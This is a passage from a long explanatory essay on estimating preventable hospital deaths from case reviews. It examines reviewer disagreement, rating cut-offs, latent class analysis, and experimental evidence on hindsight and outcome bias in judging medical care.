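If the fifth reviewer misread the record, 2.5 percent is probably closer to the truth, but if she noticed a treatable bleed that the others had missed, even 10.8 percent may be too low. We cannot tell which happened from the ratings alone, so the 1.3 percent depends on the assumption that isolated high ratings are mostly errors. That assumption seems more likely than not to be right when most reviewers disagree with the high rating.

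Leape suspects that the reviewers wanted to show that errors were less common than people claimed. He thinks the Harvard figures had made physicians defensive. The timing weakens this argument, because the reviewers worked in the late 1990s and most of the publicity followed the Institute's report in November 1999. But the reviewers could still have been biased, since the Harvard results had appeared in 1991.

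Leape also points out that the uncorrected 6 percent is close to the Harvard study's 8 percent, and takes this to confirm the high estimate. But if both studies relied on unreliable judgments of a rare event, both figures could be too high for the same reason.

In Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward called the problem of medical error "definitely big" and said that he and Hofer had questioned only the estimates of its effect on hospital deaths. He thought that errors undoubtedly did much more harm and cost much more than their effect on deaths would suggest. He also warned against using patients' short life expectancy to dismiss errors. In his view, the cases that reviewers flagged tended to involve difficult decisions about very sick patients, and many of the "errors" were differences of opinion.

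In *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (2000), Leape had already given reasons to think that record reviews undercount errors. Clinicians don't record some errors and never discover others. Autopsy studies had found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20 to 40 percent of cases. The Harvard researchers also left out some adverse events that were discovered only after the patient had gone home.

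Even perfectly consistent reviewers would miss errors that left no evidence in the record, and a statistical correction cannot recover them. Reviewers may therefore flag too many of the deaths they read about while the true number of preventable deaths is higher than their total.

Leape was less convincing about false positives. He thought it unlikely that reviewers had found adverse events that did not exist, and suggested that errors in both directions might have cancelled out, though he admitted that nobody knew. The example of 1,000 deaths shows why the errors probably would not cancel out: a reviewer who is wrong about only 5 percent of unpreventable deaths can triple the count. Leape conceded that hindsight bias would tend to inflate the number of deaths attributed to adverse events.

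Leape also reread the Harvard cases in which reviewers had attributed a death to negligence. He judged that in 14 percent of them the patient was severely ill and the adverse event tipped the balance toward death, and that in the other 86 percent the error was a major factor in the death. This is evidence against the idea that most of the patients were about to die anyway. But he had helped run the study, he knew how each case ended, and he reread only cases that reviewers had already judged negligent.

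### When a cut-off counts too few

A cut-off can also make the count too low, even if every reviewer is accurate. Abel and Lyratzopoulos imagine 100 deaths, each with a 20 percent chance of being prevented by better care. Better care would have prevented about 20 of them, but if researchers count only deaths with more than a 50 percent chance of prevention, they count none. If each death had a 60 percent chance, better care would have prevented about 60, but they would count all 100.

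Abel and Lyratzopoulos expect real deaths to be more like the 20 percent example, with many deaths that had a small chance of being prevented and few that had a large one. They suggest multiplying the reviewers' average estimate by the number of deaths, so that the small chances count toward the total.

In the Ottawa data from Kobewka and colleagues, the number of preventable deaths depends considerably on how the ratings are counted. The average rating for the 480 deaths was 5.7 out of 100, which corresponds to about 27 preventable deaths. Only 51 of the 1,920 ratings were above 50, so a single reviewer using that cut-off would flag about 13 deaths on average.

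The cut-off count also depends heavily on one reviewer. Kobewka reports that this reviewer, one of 13, rated 29 of 120 deaths above 50, so the other 12 must have given only 22 such ratings in 1,800 reviews.

If better care could not have saved a patient, the correct rating is zero, so a reviewer can only err by rating too high. These errors raise the average, and nothing offsets them. Averaging also works only if a rating of 20 means a 20 percent chance that better care would have prevented the death, and, as Manaseki-Holland and colleagues point out, there is no evidence that it does.

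The British plan to rank hospitals would also review too few deaths at each one, a problem that better ratings would not solve. Reviewing 2,000 deaths a year across about 160 hospitals means 12 or 13 per hospital, and if 5 percent are preventable, that is less than one preventable death per hospital. Abel and Lyratzopoulos therefore considered a much more favourable case, in which a computer selects deaths so well that half of them are preventable. If every hospital were equally good, chance alone would still give the apparently worst hospital 5.5 times as many preventable deaths as the apparently best.

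### Sorting deaths by their pattern of ratings

Kobewka and colleagues tried to estimate the number of preventable deaths without treating any one reviewer as correct. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups that nobody can observe directly. Kobewka compares this to judging a film's quality, which nobody can measure, from its reviews, awards and the director's earlier work.

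The researchers first choose how many groups to look for. Software then estimates the size of each group and the chance of each rating within it, using the values that best fit the reviewers' ratings. Afterwards, the researchers name the groups based on which ratings are typical of each.

The method relies on high ratings clustering on the same deaths. If the Ottawa ratings above 50 had fallen at random, about two of the 480 deaths would have received two or more of them. Under the researchers' chosen model, the expected number is about 11.

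This model had two groups of deaths. Kobewka and colleagues called the larger group "nonpreventable" because each review of a death in it had a 97 percent chance of giving a rating in the lowest quarter of the scale. The smaller group contained 8.4 percent of deaths (95 percent confidence interval, 5.2 to 11.6 percent). They called it "possibly preventable" because its ratings were mixed. Each review had a 50 percent chance of giving a rating in the lowest quarter and only a 25 percent chance of giving one above 50.

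A single reviewer who flags deaths rated above 50 therefore has a sensitivity of 25 percent for this group and a specificity of 99.4 percent. Out of 1,000 deaths, 84 would belong to the group, and the reviewer would flag 21 of them along with five or six deaths outside it. This total is less than a third of the group's size because the typical Ottawa reviewer rarely gave a high rating. The invented reviewer at the start of this section, by contrast, counted too many deaths because she flagged them too readily.

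Kobewka and colleagues say that better care would have prevented only some of the 84 deaths per 1,000 in this group, and they cannot tell how many. The 25 percent measures how often reviewers give a high rating to deaths in a group that the researchers derived from the same ratings, not how well reviewers recognise deaths that were truly preventable.

The size of the group is also uncertain. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0 to 32.1 percent, and the one for specificity from 54.6 to 99.7 percent. In his thesis, Kobewka preferred another model of the same data, in which 6.2 percent of deaths were possibly preventable and each reviewer had a 31 percent chance of rating such a death more likely preventable than not. High ratings in about 2.7 percent of reviews could therefore come from a small group of deaths or from a larger group that is harder to recognise.

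Accounting for prognosis reduced the count here as well. The model assigned 31 of the 480 deaths to the possibly preventable group. For four of those 31, at least half the reviewers thought both that action in hospital could have helped prevent the death and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later. Those four are 0.8 percent of all 480 deaths, close to Hayward and Hofer's 0.5 percent.

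Latent class analysis assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes about the deaths within each group. The Ottawa researchers distributed the cases at random, so the harshest reviewer rated a random quarter of the deaths. But all four reviewers of a death knew that the patient had died and read the same summary, which listed every aspect of care that might have been better. If a harmless lapse looked fatal as a result, several of them could rate the death as more preventable for the same mistaken reason, and the analysis would count their agreement as evidence that the death was possibly preventable.

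## Hindsight bias: why a known outcome looks foreseeable

Psychologists study how knowing an outcome affects judgment by giving people the same evidence with different endings or no ending. If people's estimates of what was likely beforehand vary with the ending, the difference cannot come from the evidence.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, the students read passages of about 150 words. One described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy.

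Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other groups read an extra sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. These are the average estimates of 100 students for the Gurkha campaign:

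| Outcome | Readers told no outcome | Readers told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each outcome looked more likely to the readers who thought it had happened. The right-hand column adds up to 171 percent, so these four groups cannot all have been right about what the passage showed.

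Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with different passages and students, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only 2.1 percent of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent. A reviewer could likewise overestimate how foreseeable a harm was while sincerely accepting that it might not have happened.

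The outcome also changed which facts seemed important to students, who rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who did not know the outcome.

These results do not yet prove that anyone made a mistake, because people can learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four campaigns just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If she hears of another Gurkha victory, she can reasonably raise her estimate above 50 percent.

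He dealt with this problem in his second experiment by telling 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Anything they had learned from the outcome should have made no difference to their answers. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not been given an outcome. The instruction reduced the effect only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance.

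This comparison is weaker because the estimates made without an outcome came from the first experiment and partly from students at a different university. The effect also varied widely between passages, averaging about 14 points for one of the psychotherapy patients but only about 1 point for the Gurkha campaign, which Fischhoff attributes to sampling error.

The third experiment is the closest to a case review. Fischhoff asked 94 students from the same class to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Some of the 94 had read an outcome and some had not. Those who had read one guessed 8.7 points higher on average, so they expected people without their knowledge to have seen what they saw. A reviewer has much the same task when asked what a competent doctor would have thought on the evening the man with dull abdominal pain came to hospital.

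### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of research on the subject, distinguish three components of the bias:

- Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen").
- Inevitability is the belief that events had to turn out as they did ("It had to happen").
- Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome oneself ("I knew it would happen").

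Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated memory distortion using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

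Memory distortion matters mainly for the clinicians who treated the patient, because a reviewer who never made a forecast cannot misremember one. The doctor who sent the man home might later remember being more worried about the man's appendix than he was at the time.

The other two components, inevitability and foreseeability, can both affect a reviewer. Inevitability distorts the estimate of how likely the harm was. For example, the rupture may look like the natural course of the man's illness from the first evening. Foreseeability distorts how the reviewer judges the doctor. Strictly, it concerns only what reviewers believe they would have known themselves, but Fischhoff's third experiment suggests that people readily assume others would have known it too. "I would have suspected appendicitis" then becomes "a competent doctor would have suspected appendicitis", which is a judgment about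 the standard of care.

The reviewer and the treating doctor may err in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a situation that went badly tend to say they could never have foreseen it, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. If this holds in hospitals, it could help explain why clinicians so often dispute a committee's findings. It would also mean that we cannot assume the doctor's own account is unbiased.

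Roese and Vohs acknowledge that there is still little evidence for separating the three components. The distinction is useful here mainly because it shows that a reviewer cannot avoid hindsight bias just by having a good memory.

### How knowing the outcome changes the case

Suppose a reviewer reads the record of the man with dull abdominal pain, knowing that his appendix later ruptured.

The reviewer first updates her picture of the case. Roese and Vohs describe this as a largely automatic process of joining new information to what one already knows. She now sees the dull pain, an ambiguous symptom that usually means something minor, as the beginning of appendicitis. Fischhoff also favours this kind of explanation because it accounts for why people don't notice the change. Making sense of what we learn feels so natural that we may not realise our view of the earlier facts has shifted.

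Some evidence suggests that hindsight bias is a by-product of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. Their memories shifted towards the true values even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. This knowledge made their original estimates harder to recall, but it also improved their estimates for new objects.

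The updated picture then makes details that fit the outcome easier to recall than details that don't. In a study by Carli that Roese and Vohs describe, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted that ending. Our reviewer might remember the pain around the navel, a common early sign of appendicitis, more readily than the soft abdomen and normal blood tests.

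She also connects the remaining details into an explanation, in which the inflammation started, the doctor did not order a scan, and the appendix burst. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation. Even a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

The reviewer may then mistake the ease of explaining the rupture for ease of predicting it. Researchers have tested this by asking people for either two explanations of an outcome, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. People asked for two found the outcome more foreseeable, although they had given fewer reasons for it. The effect disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. This suggests people were relying on how easy the task felt as well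 as on the reasons themselves.

Explaining an outcome is easier than predicting it because the reviewer already knows what happened. Fischhoff compares working backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone coming from the entrance would get lost. On the first evening, the man's symptoms could have led to many diagnoses, but a reviewer who knows he ended up in the operating theatre only has to trace one path back to them.

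*Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) describes a medical student and a nursing student treating a simulated patient who feels sick and dizzy. His blood pressure drops slightly, so they work hard to set up a drip. His blood pressure recovers briefly, then falls quickly, and his heart stops. Only then does the medical student send the nursing student for help. Afterwards the medical student says he should have asked for help much earlier, and the instructor agrees.

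That may be good advice, but earlier, the medical student would have had to give up his only assistant while the drip still seemed urgent and the diagnosis was unclear. Motavalli and Nestel point out that the same treatment might have delayed or prevented the collapse. If it had, few people would have thought the call for help was late. They offer this as an illustration, not an experiment.

The form that reviewers fill in could make the problem worse. Roese and Vohs report that thinking about how events might have gone differently can increase hindsight bias if it draws attention to one cause that neatly explains the outcome. One such thought is "if she had trained harder, she would have won". Asking whether different care would have averted the harm invites the same kind of thought. A reviewer who has just decided that a scan would have saved the man's appendix might therefore find the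 rupture more foreseeable. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects, not a finding about review forms.

### Physicians who know the diagnosis

Students who read about an unfamiliar war might be easier to mislead than doctors who read about a patient. In 1981, Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues published an experiment in which 75 physicians read the history of a 37-year-old bartender. His left knee had become painful, hot and swollen, and a few days later so had his left wrist and right knee. Some of his test results were still pending.

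The physicians assigned probabilities to four possible diagnoses. A foresight group did so without knowing the diagnosis. Four hindsight groups each read an opening sentence that named a different one as the diagnosis. The researchers asked the hindsight groups to make an independent assessment.

The foresight group gave Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis, a probability of 44 percent and gout 29 percent. The remaining 27 percent was split between hepatitis and arthritis after a streptococcal infection. Hindsight bias appeared only for these two less likely diagnoses. Physicians who had read that one of them was correct were two to three times as likely as the foresight group to favour it.

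Fischhoff similarly found that a reported outcome had more effect on the odds people gave it when it had seemed less likely beforehand. This is worrying for case review, because when a reasonable decision ends badly, the harm was often unlikely.

The bartender experiment had only about 15 physicians per group. Some of the physicians may also have treated the opening sentence as a colleague's opinion worth some weight. A study of nurses described by Motavalli and Nestel has the same weakness. The nurses tended to choose a diagnosis that a physician had stated, even when it was wrong, but they may have been deferring to the physician.

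Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) used real diagnoses in their study of 160 physicians and trainees at clinicopathological conferences. At these meetings, a young doctor who has not seen the autopsy report presents the case of a patient who has died, goes through the possible diagnoses and chooses one. The pathologist then announces the answer. Half the audience estimated the probability of five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half did so afterwards, as if they had not heard the answer.

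Arkes gave a fuller account in *The Consequences of the Hindsight Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2013), which the online text *Hindsight* quotes at length. The researchers divided the audience by experience and the cases by difficulty. In three of the four resulting groups, physicians who had heard the answer gave it a higher probability, by about 12 percentage points on average. The exception was the most senior physicians judging the hardest cases. Arkes says they realised that they would probably have missed the diagnosis because the disease was so rare or its presentation so unusual. (His account mentions eight conferences, while the original abstract mentions four.)

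The senior physicians' result seems to conflict with the bartender experiment, where the bias appeared only for the unlikely diagnoses. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that a surprising answer increases the bias only if people can make sense of it. Physicians might easily reinterpret a swollen knee to fit another diagnosis, but a very rare disease may still surprise them after the autopsy.

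A hospital also cannot assume that expertise protects reviewers from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found in 1991 that experts showed less hindsight bias, but Guilbault and colleagues found in 2004 that expertise and the bias were unrelated. The later result deserves more weight because it drew on more studies and defined expertise more strictly, although senior physicians may still have an advantage in cases they recognise as very hard.

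The physicians in these medical experiments also chose from a short list of diagnoses, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to think of the right diagnosis without one. Reviewers who know the answer could overlook that difficulty, so the experiments may underestimate the bias in real reviews.

Roese and Vohs describe a lawsuit in which a physician testifies that a colleague should have seen a tumour on an old X-ray. The old X-ray looks normal to the unaided eye, but the testifying physician has seen a later one on which the tumour is unmistakable. Even if he could now point to a faint shadow in the right place on the old X-ray, that would not show that a doctor searching the whole image, without knowing where to look or whether there was a tumour at all, would probably have noticed it.

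### Do the results replicate?

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. They report the size of the bias as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73 percent of people who do not. This is close to the result of Fischhoff's first experiment, in which slightly over 70 percent of students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than the average from students who had not. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen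 and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people and found a d of 0.40 for judgments about the future.

The evidence against the effect comes from a Brazilian preprint, also titled *Hindsight Bias*. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people and found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight. When they combined all their comparisons, d was 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. One of these figures is probably a misprint, because an interval like this is normally centred on the estimate and its midpoint is 0.22.

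Either value would be much smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found. But a small effect is easy to miss. If the researchers divided their participants evenly between one group that wasn't told an outcome and four that were, each group had about 86 people, and a single comparison between two groups would miss a true d of 0.2 about three times out of four. Seda and colleagues conclude that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability. That seems too strong given the larger successful replication, but their result is a good reason not to assume that the bias is always substantial.

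The other failed replication on FORRT's list, Pinto (2024), also examined depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words. The two reports may come from the same project, so they should not count as two independent failures without further checking.

### When a small shift changes the verdict

An average shift of around 10 percentage points can change a verdict when a case is close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable care.

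Suppose competent doctors would scan any patient with at least a 5 percent chance of appendicitis. A reviewer knows that a patient's appendix ruptured after a doctor decided not to scan him, and knowing this doubles the odds she assigns to his having had appendicitis on the first evening. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) Doubling is about the average effect in Fischhoff's first experiment.

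| True chance on the first evening | Reviewer's estimate | Correct verdict | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2% | 3.9% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 4% | 7.7% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 10% | 18.2% | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The bias changes the verdict only when the true chance was between about 2.6 and 5 percent. The man with dull pain had a 2 percent chance of appendicitis, so a reviewer with average hindsight bias would still clear his doctor. If the chance was 10 percent, the doctor should have ordered a scan, and the bias only makes the reviewer more certain of a correct verdict.

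With a stronger bias, reviewers would also condemn the man's doctor. The largest effect in Fischhoff's first experiment multiplied the odds by 3.5, which would turn 2 percent into 6.7 percent. A jump from 2 to 30 percent would require multiplying the odds by 21, a factor six times as large. But the least likely outcome in that experiment had an average foresight probability of 6.3 percent, so the results don't show how much people exaggerate the probability of rarer outcomes.

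Zwaan and Singh note that doctors often test for a severe disease even when its probability is low. In such cases, failing to test may become unacceptable at a probability of only a few percent, and a shift of three or four percentage points in a reviewer's estimate can cross that threshold. If Hayward was right that the deaths reviewers flag tend to involve difficult decisions, many of those decisions would be close to the threshold, where even a small bias can make an acceptable decision look like an error.

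## Outcome bias: the same care rated worse after a bad result

A reviewer can estimate the risk correctly and still judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly. Suppose the reviewer of the man with dull abdominal pain has reliable figures showing that 2 in 100 patients with his findings have appendicitis. She writes "2 percent" on the form, so hindsight has not distorted her estimate. She then rates the doctor's decision as poor, although she would have called it reasonable if the man had recovered at home. This is outcome bias, because she is rating the decision by its result even though she learns nothing from the result about how the doctor made it.

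Knowing that the outcome was bad can lower a rating of care in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the harm look more likely than it was, so accepting the risk looks worse. Outcome bias lowers the rating even if the estimated risk stays the same. Both can affect the same review, so researchers who want to isolate outcome bias have to tell people the odds of harm.

### Known odds and a bad result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

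On these figures, men who have the operation live an average of 13.8 more years (92 percent of 15), compared with 10 years without it. A physician who made the same choice for 100 such men would expect eight of them to die from the operation, so one death is not evidence that the choice was wrong.

Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 meant that the two were equally good. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

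The students rated seven pairs of medical cases that differed only in the result. They rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of the comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Each student read both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, such as a reason this patient was a poor candidate for surgery. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have hidden knowledge. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $100 for an even chance of $200 or nothing. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 3.0 on average if he won and −8.9 if he lost.

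Even the result of the option he did not choose affected the ratings. When he took the certain $100, his decision scored 18.1 if the gamble would have lost and 12.4 if it would have won. This could matter for case review. A reviewer who decides that different care would have averted the harm is also deciding that the rejected option would have turned out better, and she may then think less of the doctor for rejecting it. Baron and Hershey showed this effect only for gambles, since in medicine people usually cannot know how the other option would have ended.

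In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a decision-making class whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one.

A black card suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, so switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one. The student who lost had therefore decided better than the student who won. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 people became more willing to let the student choose and only one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

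People can show this bias without noticing it or approving of it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 students in the first experiment whether a decision's outcome should affect its rating. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. Four of the eight said outcomes had not influenced them, but all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that turned out well.

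The effect was sometimes small. In a later experiment, the researchers stated that the physician had no further information and would not perform the operation, and they excluded ratings from people who thought the outcome should count. The better outcome raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points on average on the 60-point scale.

### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. Before rating the decision, everyone had to correctly answer questions about the 8 percent risk and the result. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

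| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after death |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The standardised differences (d) were large, at 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The average rating after a death was still on the "correct" side of the scale, so the bad result weakened people's approval but usually did not reverse it. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication of Baron and Hershey's study, and as successful.

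Most people in the replication, unlike the students in the original, thought the outcome should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Many of them may therefore have given the lower rating because they thought outcomes matter when evaluating a decision, not because they failed to follow their own standard. Only 44 people said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and they still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success, compared with 1.1 points among all participants.

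Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in that situation would choose the operation. Those who had read about a success were more likely to think so (4.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.78 after a death). The difference is small, but the question resembles the one reviewers answer when they decide what a competent practitioner would have done. The outcome may therefore still influence reviewers' answers when they are asked about the standard of care instead of their own opinion.

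The replication tested one scenario on members of the public, and no group read the scenario without an outcome. It also doesn't show whether outcomes distort other kinds of judgment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, a preprint on how outcomes affect ratings of whether a decision was ethical, did not confirm the original result in its main analysis.

### The same anaesthetic, a worse injury

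Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested practising specialists. They took 21 cases of anaesthetic complications from a collection of closed malpractice claims and wrote a copy of each, changing only the severity of the injury from mild and temporary to severe and permanent, or the reverse.

The 112 anaesthesiologists who judged the care each read only one version of any case. They were about 30 percent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

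Caplan and colleagues changed the injuries in both directions, making mild ones severe and severe ones mild. If they had only compared real mild injuries with real severe ones, worse care could have explained both the severe injuries and the harsh ratings. But Cooper notes in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report of a talk by Cheney, that reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent, whichever version was the original.

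Every patient in this experiment was injured, so the anaesthesiologists were reacting to how severe the injury was, not just to the fact that there was one. Severity often depends on the patient's health or on luck. But the anaesthesiologists did not know the odds of each injury, so hindsight bias may have contributed to the difference. The experiment also had no version of the cases without an outcome, so we cannot tell whether severe injuries made reviewers too harsh or mild ones made them too lenient.

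Cheney also described a study in which pairs of reviewers independently judged the same claims. Their agreement on whether care was appropriate was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but only slight when it was temporary. Cooper's report suggests that reviewers may have agreed more about permanent injuries because they tended to condemn the care in those cases. This supports Nabhan and colleagues' argument that knowing the outcome can inflate agreement.

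But a bad outcome can also make people disagree more. In the replication of the bypass case, ratings of the physician's decision were almost twice as spread out after a death as after a success (standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.84). Some people still approved of the decision, while others disapproved.

### Does a bad result condemn, or a good one excuse?

To find out which way an outcome shifts reviewers' judgments, researchers need some reviewers who don't know it. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent short written cases, or vignettes, to Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and 191 took part. Four of the vignettes described care ranging from excellent to poor. For each of these, the researchers randomly gave each physician a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome.

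The physicians said whether the care was adequate and estimated the probability of a bad outcome. These are the results for three of the cases:

| Case and quality of care | Outcome given | Rated care adequate | Estimated risk of bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| Trauma, below-average care | Good | 43% | 32% |
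| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

The bad outcome in the abdominal pain case was a perforated appendix, as in the case of the man with dull pain. Of the physicians who were not told the outcome, 84 percent approved of the care. Learning of a good outcome raised approval by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance, but the perforation lowered it by 40, so more than half of the physicians who were told of it rejected the care.

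A shared bias can have more effect when several reviewers vote. Suppose three physicians judge the abdominal pain case independently and the majority decides. The majority will find the care adequate about 93 percent of the time if none of them knows the outcome, and about 41 percent of the time if all three know about the perforation. The gap is 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for a single reviewer, because a majority vote strengthens whichever opinion is already more common.

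In the chest pain case, the good outcome changed opinions more than the bad one did. Of the physicians who read no outcome, 8 percent thought the care was adequate, compared with 24 percent of those who read that the patient recovered. The figure was three points lower with the bad outcome than with no outcome. If the three groups were the same size, the 16-point increase amounts to only about ten physicians, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

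So few physicians approved of the care to begin with that the bad outcome could hardly have lowered the rating further, but it still raised the estimated risk from 49 to 62 percent. A bad result can therefore affect how reviewers see a case even when their yes-or-no verdict has almost no room to change. In the trauma case, 31 percent approved of the care without knowing the outcome, so approval could move in either direction. The good outcome raised it by 12 points and the bad one lowered it by 22.

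Hospitals mostly review cases that ended badly, so outcome bias is more likely to make their reviewers condemn acceptable care than excuse poor care. Plaum and colleagues recommend reviewing cases regardless of outcome, to catch poor care in cases that ended well.

These ratings do not separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. The physicians who learned of the perforation put its probability at 32 percent instead of 15, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If they believed the patient had faced a one-in-three risk, they could have judged the care inadequate for that reason alone. Baron and Hershey's experiments show that an outcome can lower ratings without changing the odds, but we cannot tell how much of the 40-point drop came from each bias.

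The fourth case involved a headache and excellent care. Physicians rated the care about equally well whatever the outcome, and their average estimates of the risk stayed between 7 and 8 percent. Plaum and colleagues suggest that everyone recognised the bad outcome as rare. Alternatively, the physicians may have found nothing to criticise. With only one such case, we cannot separate these explanations or assume that excellent care always protects a doctor from a harsh review.

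The four cases came from an earlier American study by Gupta and colleagues, which used six. According to Plaum and colleagues, the Americans also found large differences in the other three cases but no significant difference in the headache case. Gupta and colleagues suggested that outcome bias may be stronger when the care is worse. The Dutch figures support this only in part, because the bad outcome lowered approval most in the case with good care.

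Neither study found that years of experience made a difference. About two-thirds of the Dutch physicians had worked for at least ten years, so inexperience cannot explain their ratings. But only about a fifth of the invited emergency physicians took part, and just one participant had experience with a medical disciplinary committee.

### Supervisors grading the same mistake

Outcome bias also affects how senior doctors assess trainees. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave six vignettes to 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered with antibiotics or got worse because he had a clot.

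Each supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones. They scored the trainee's performance from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest passing grade in the Netherlands. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, so the same reasoning would typically pass or fail depending on the patient's outcome.

It is less clear which score was fairer. In every case, the trainee had failed to consider or test for a plausible alternative diagnosis. Supervisors may have been too harsh when the patient suffered, or they may have overlooked a real mistake when the patient recovered. As in Caplan's experiment, nobody judged the cases without being told an outcome.

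In their written feedback, supervisors made more negative comments after a bad outcome (an average of 2.35 per case, compared with 1.80) but about the same number of positive ones. Of all the comments, 97 percent concerned the trainee's reasoning or actions, not the result. Someone reading the feedback on one case might therefore find every criticism reasonable and not realise that the supervisor would have made fewer if the patient had recovered.

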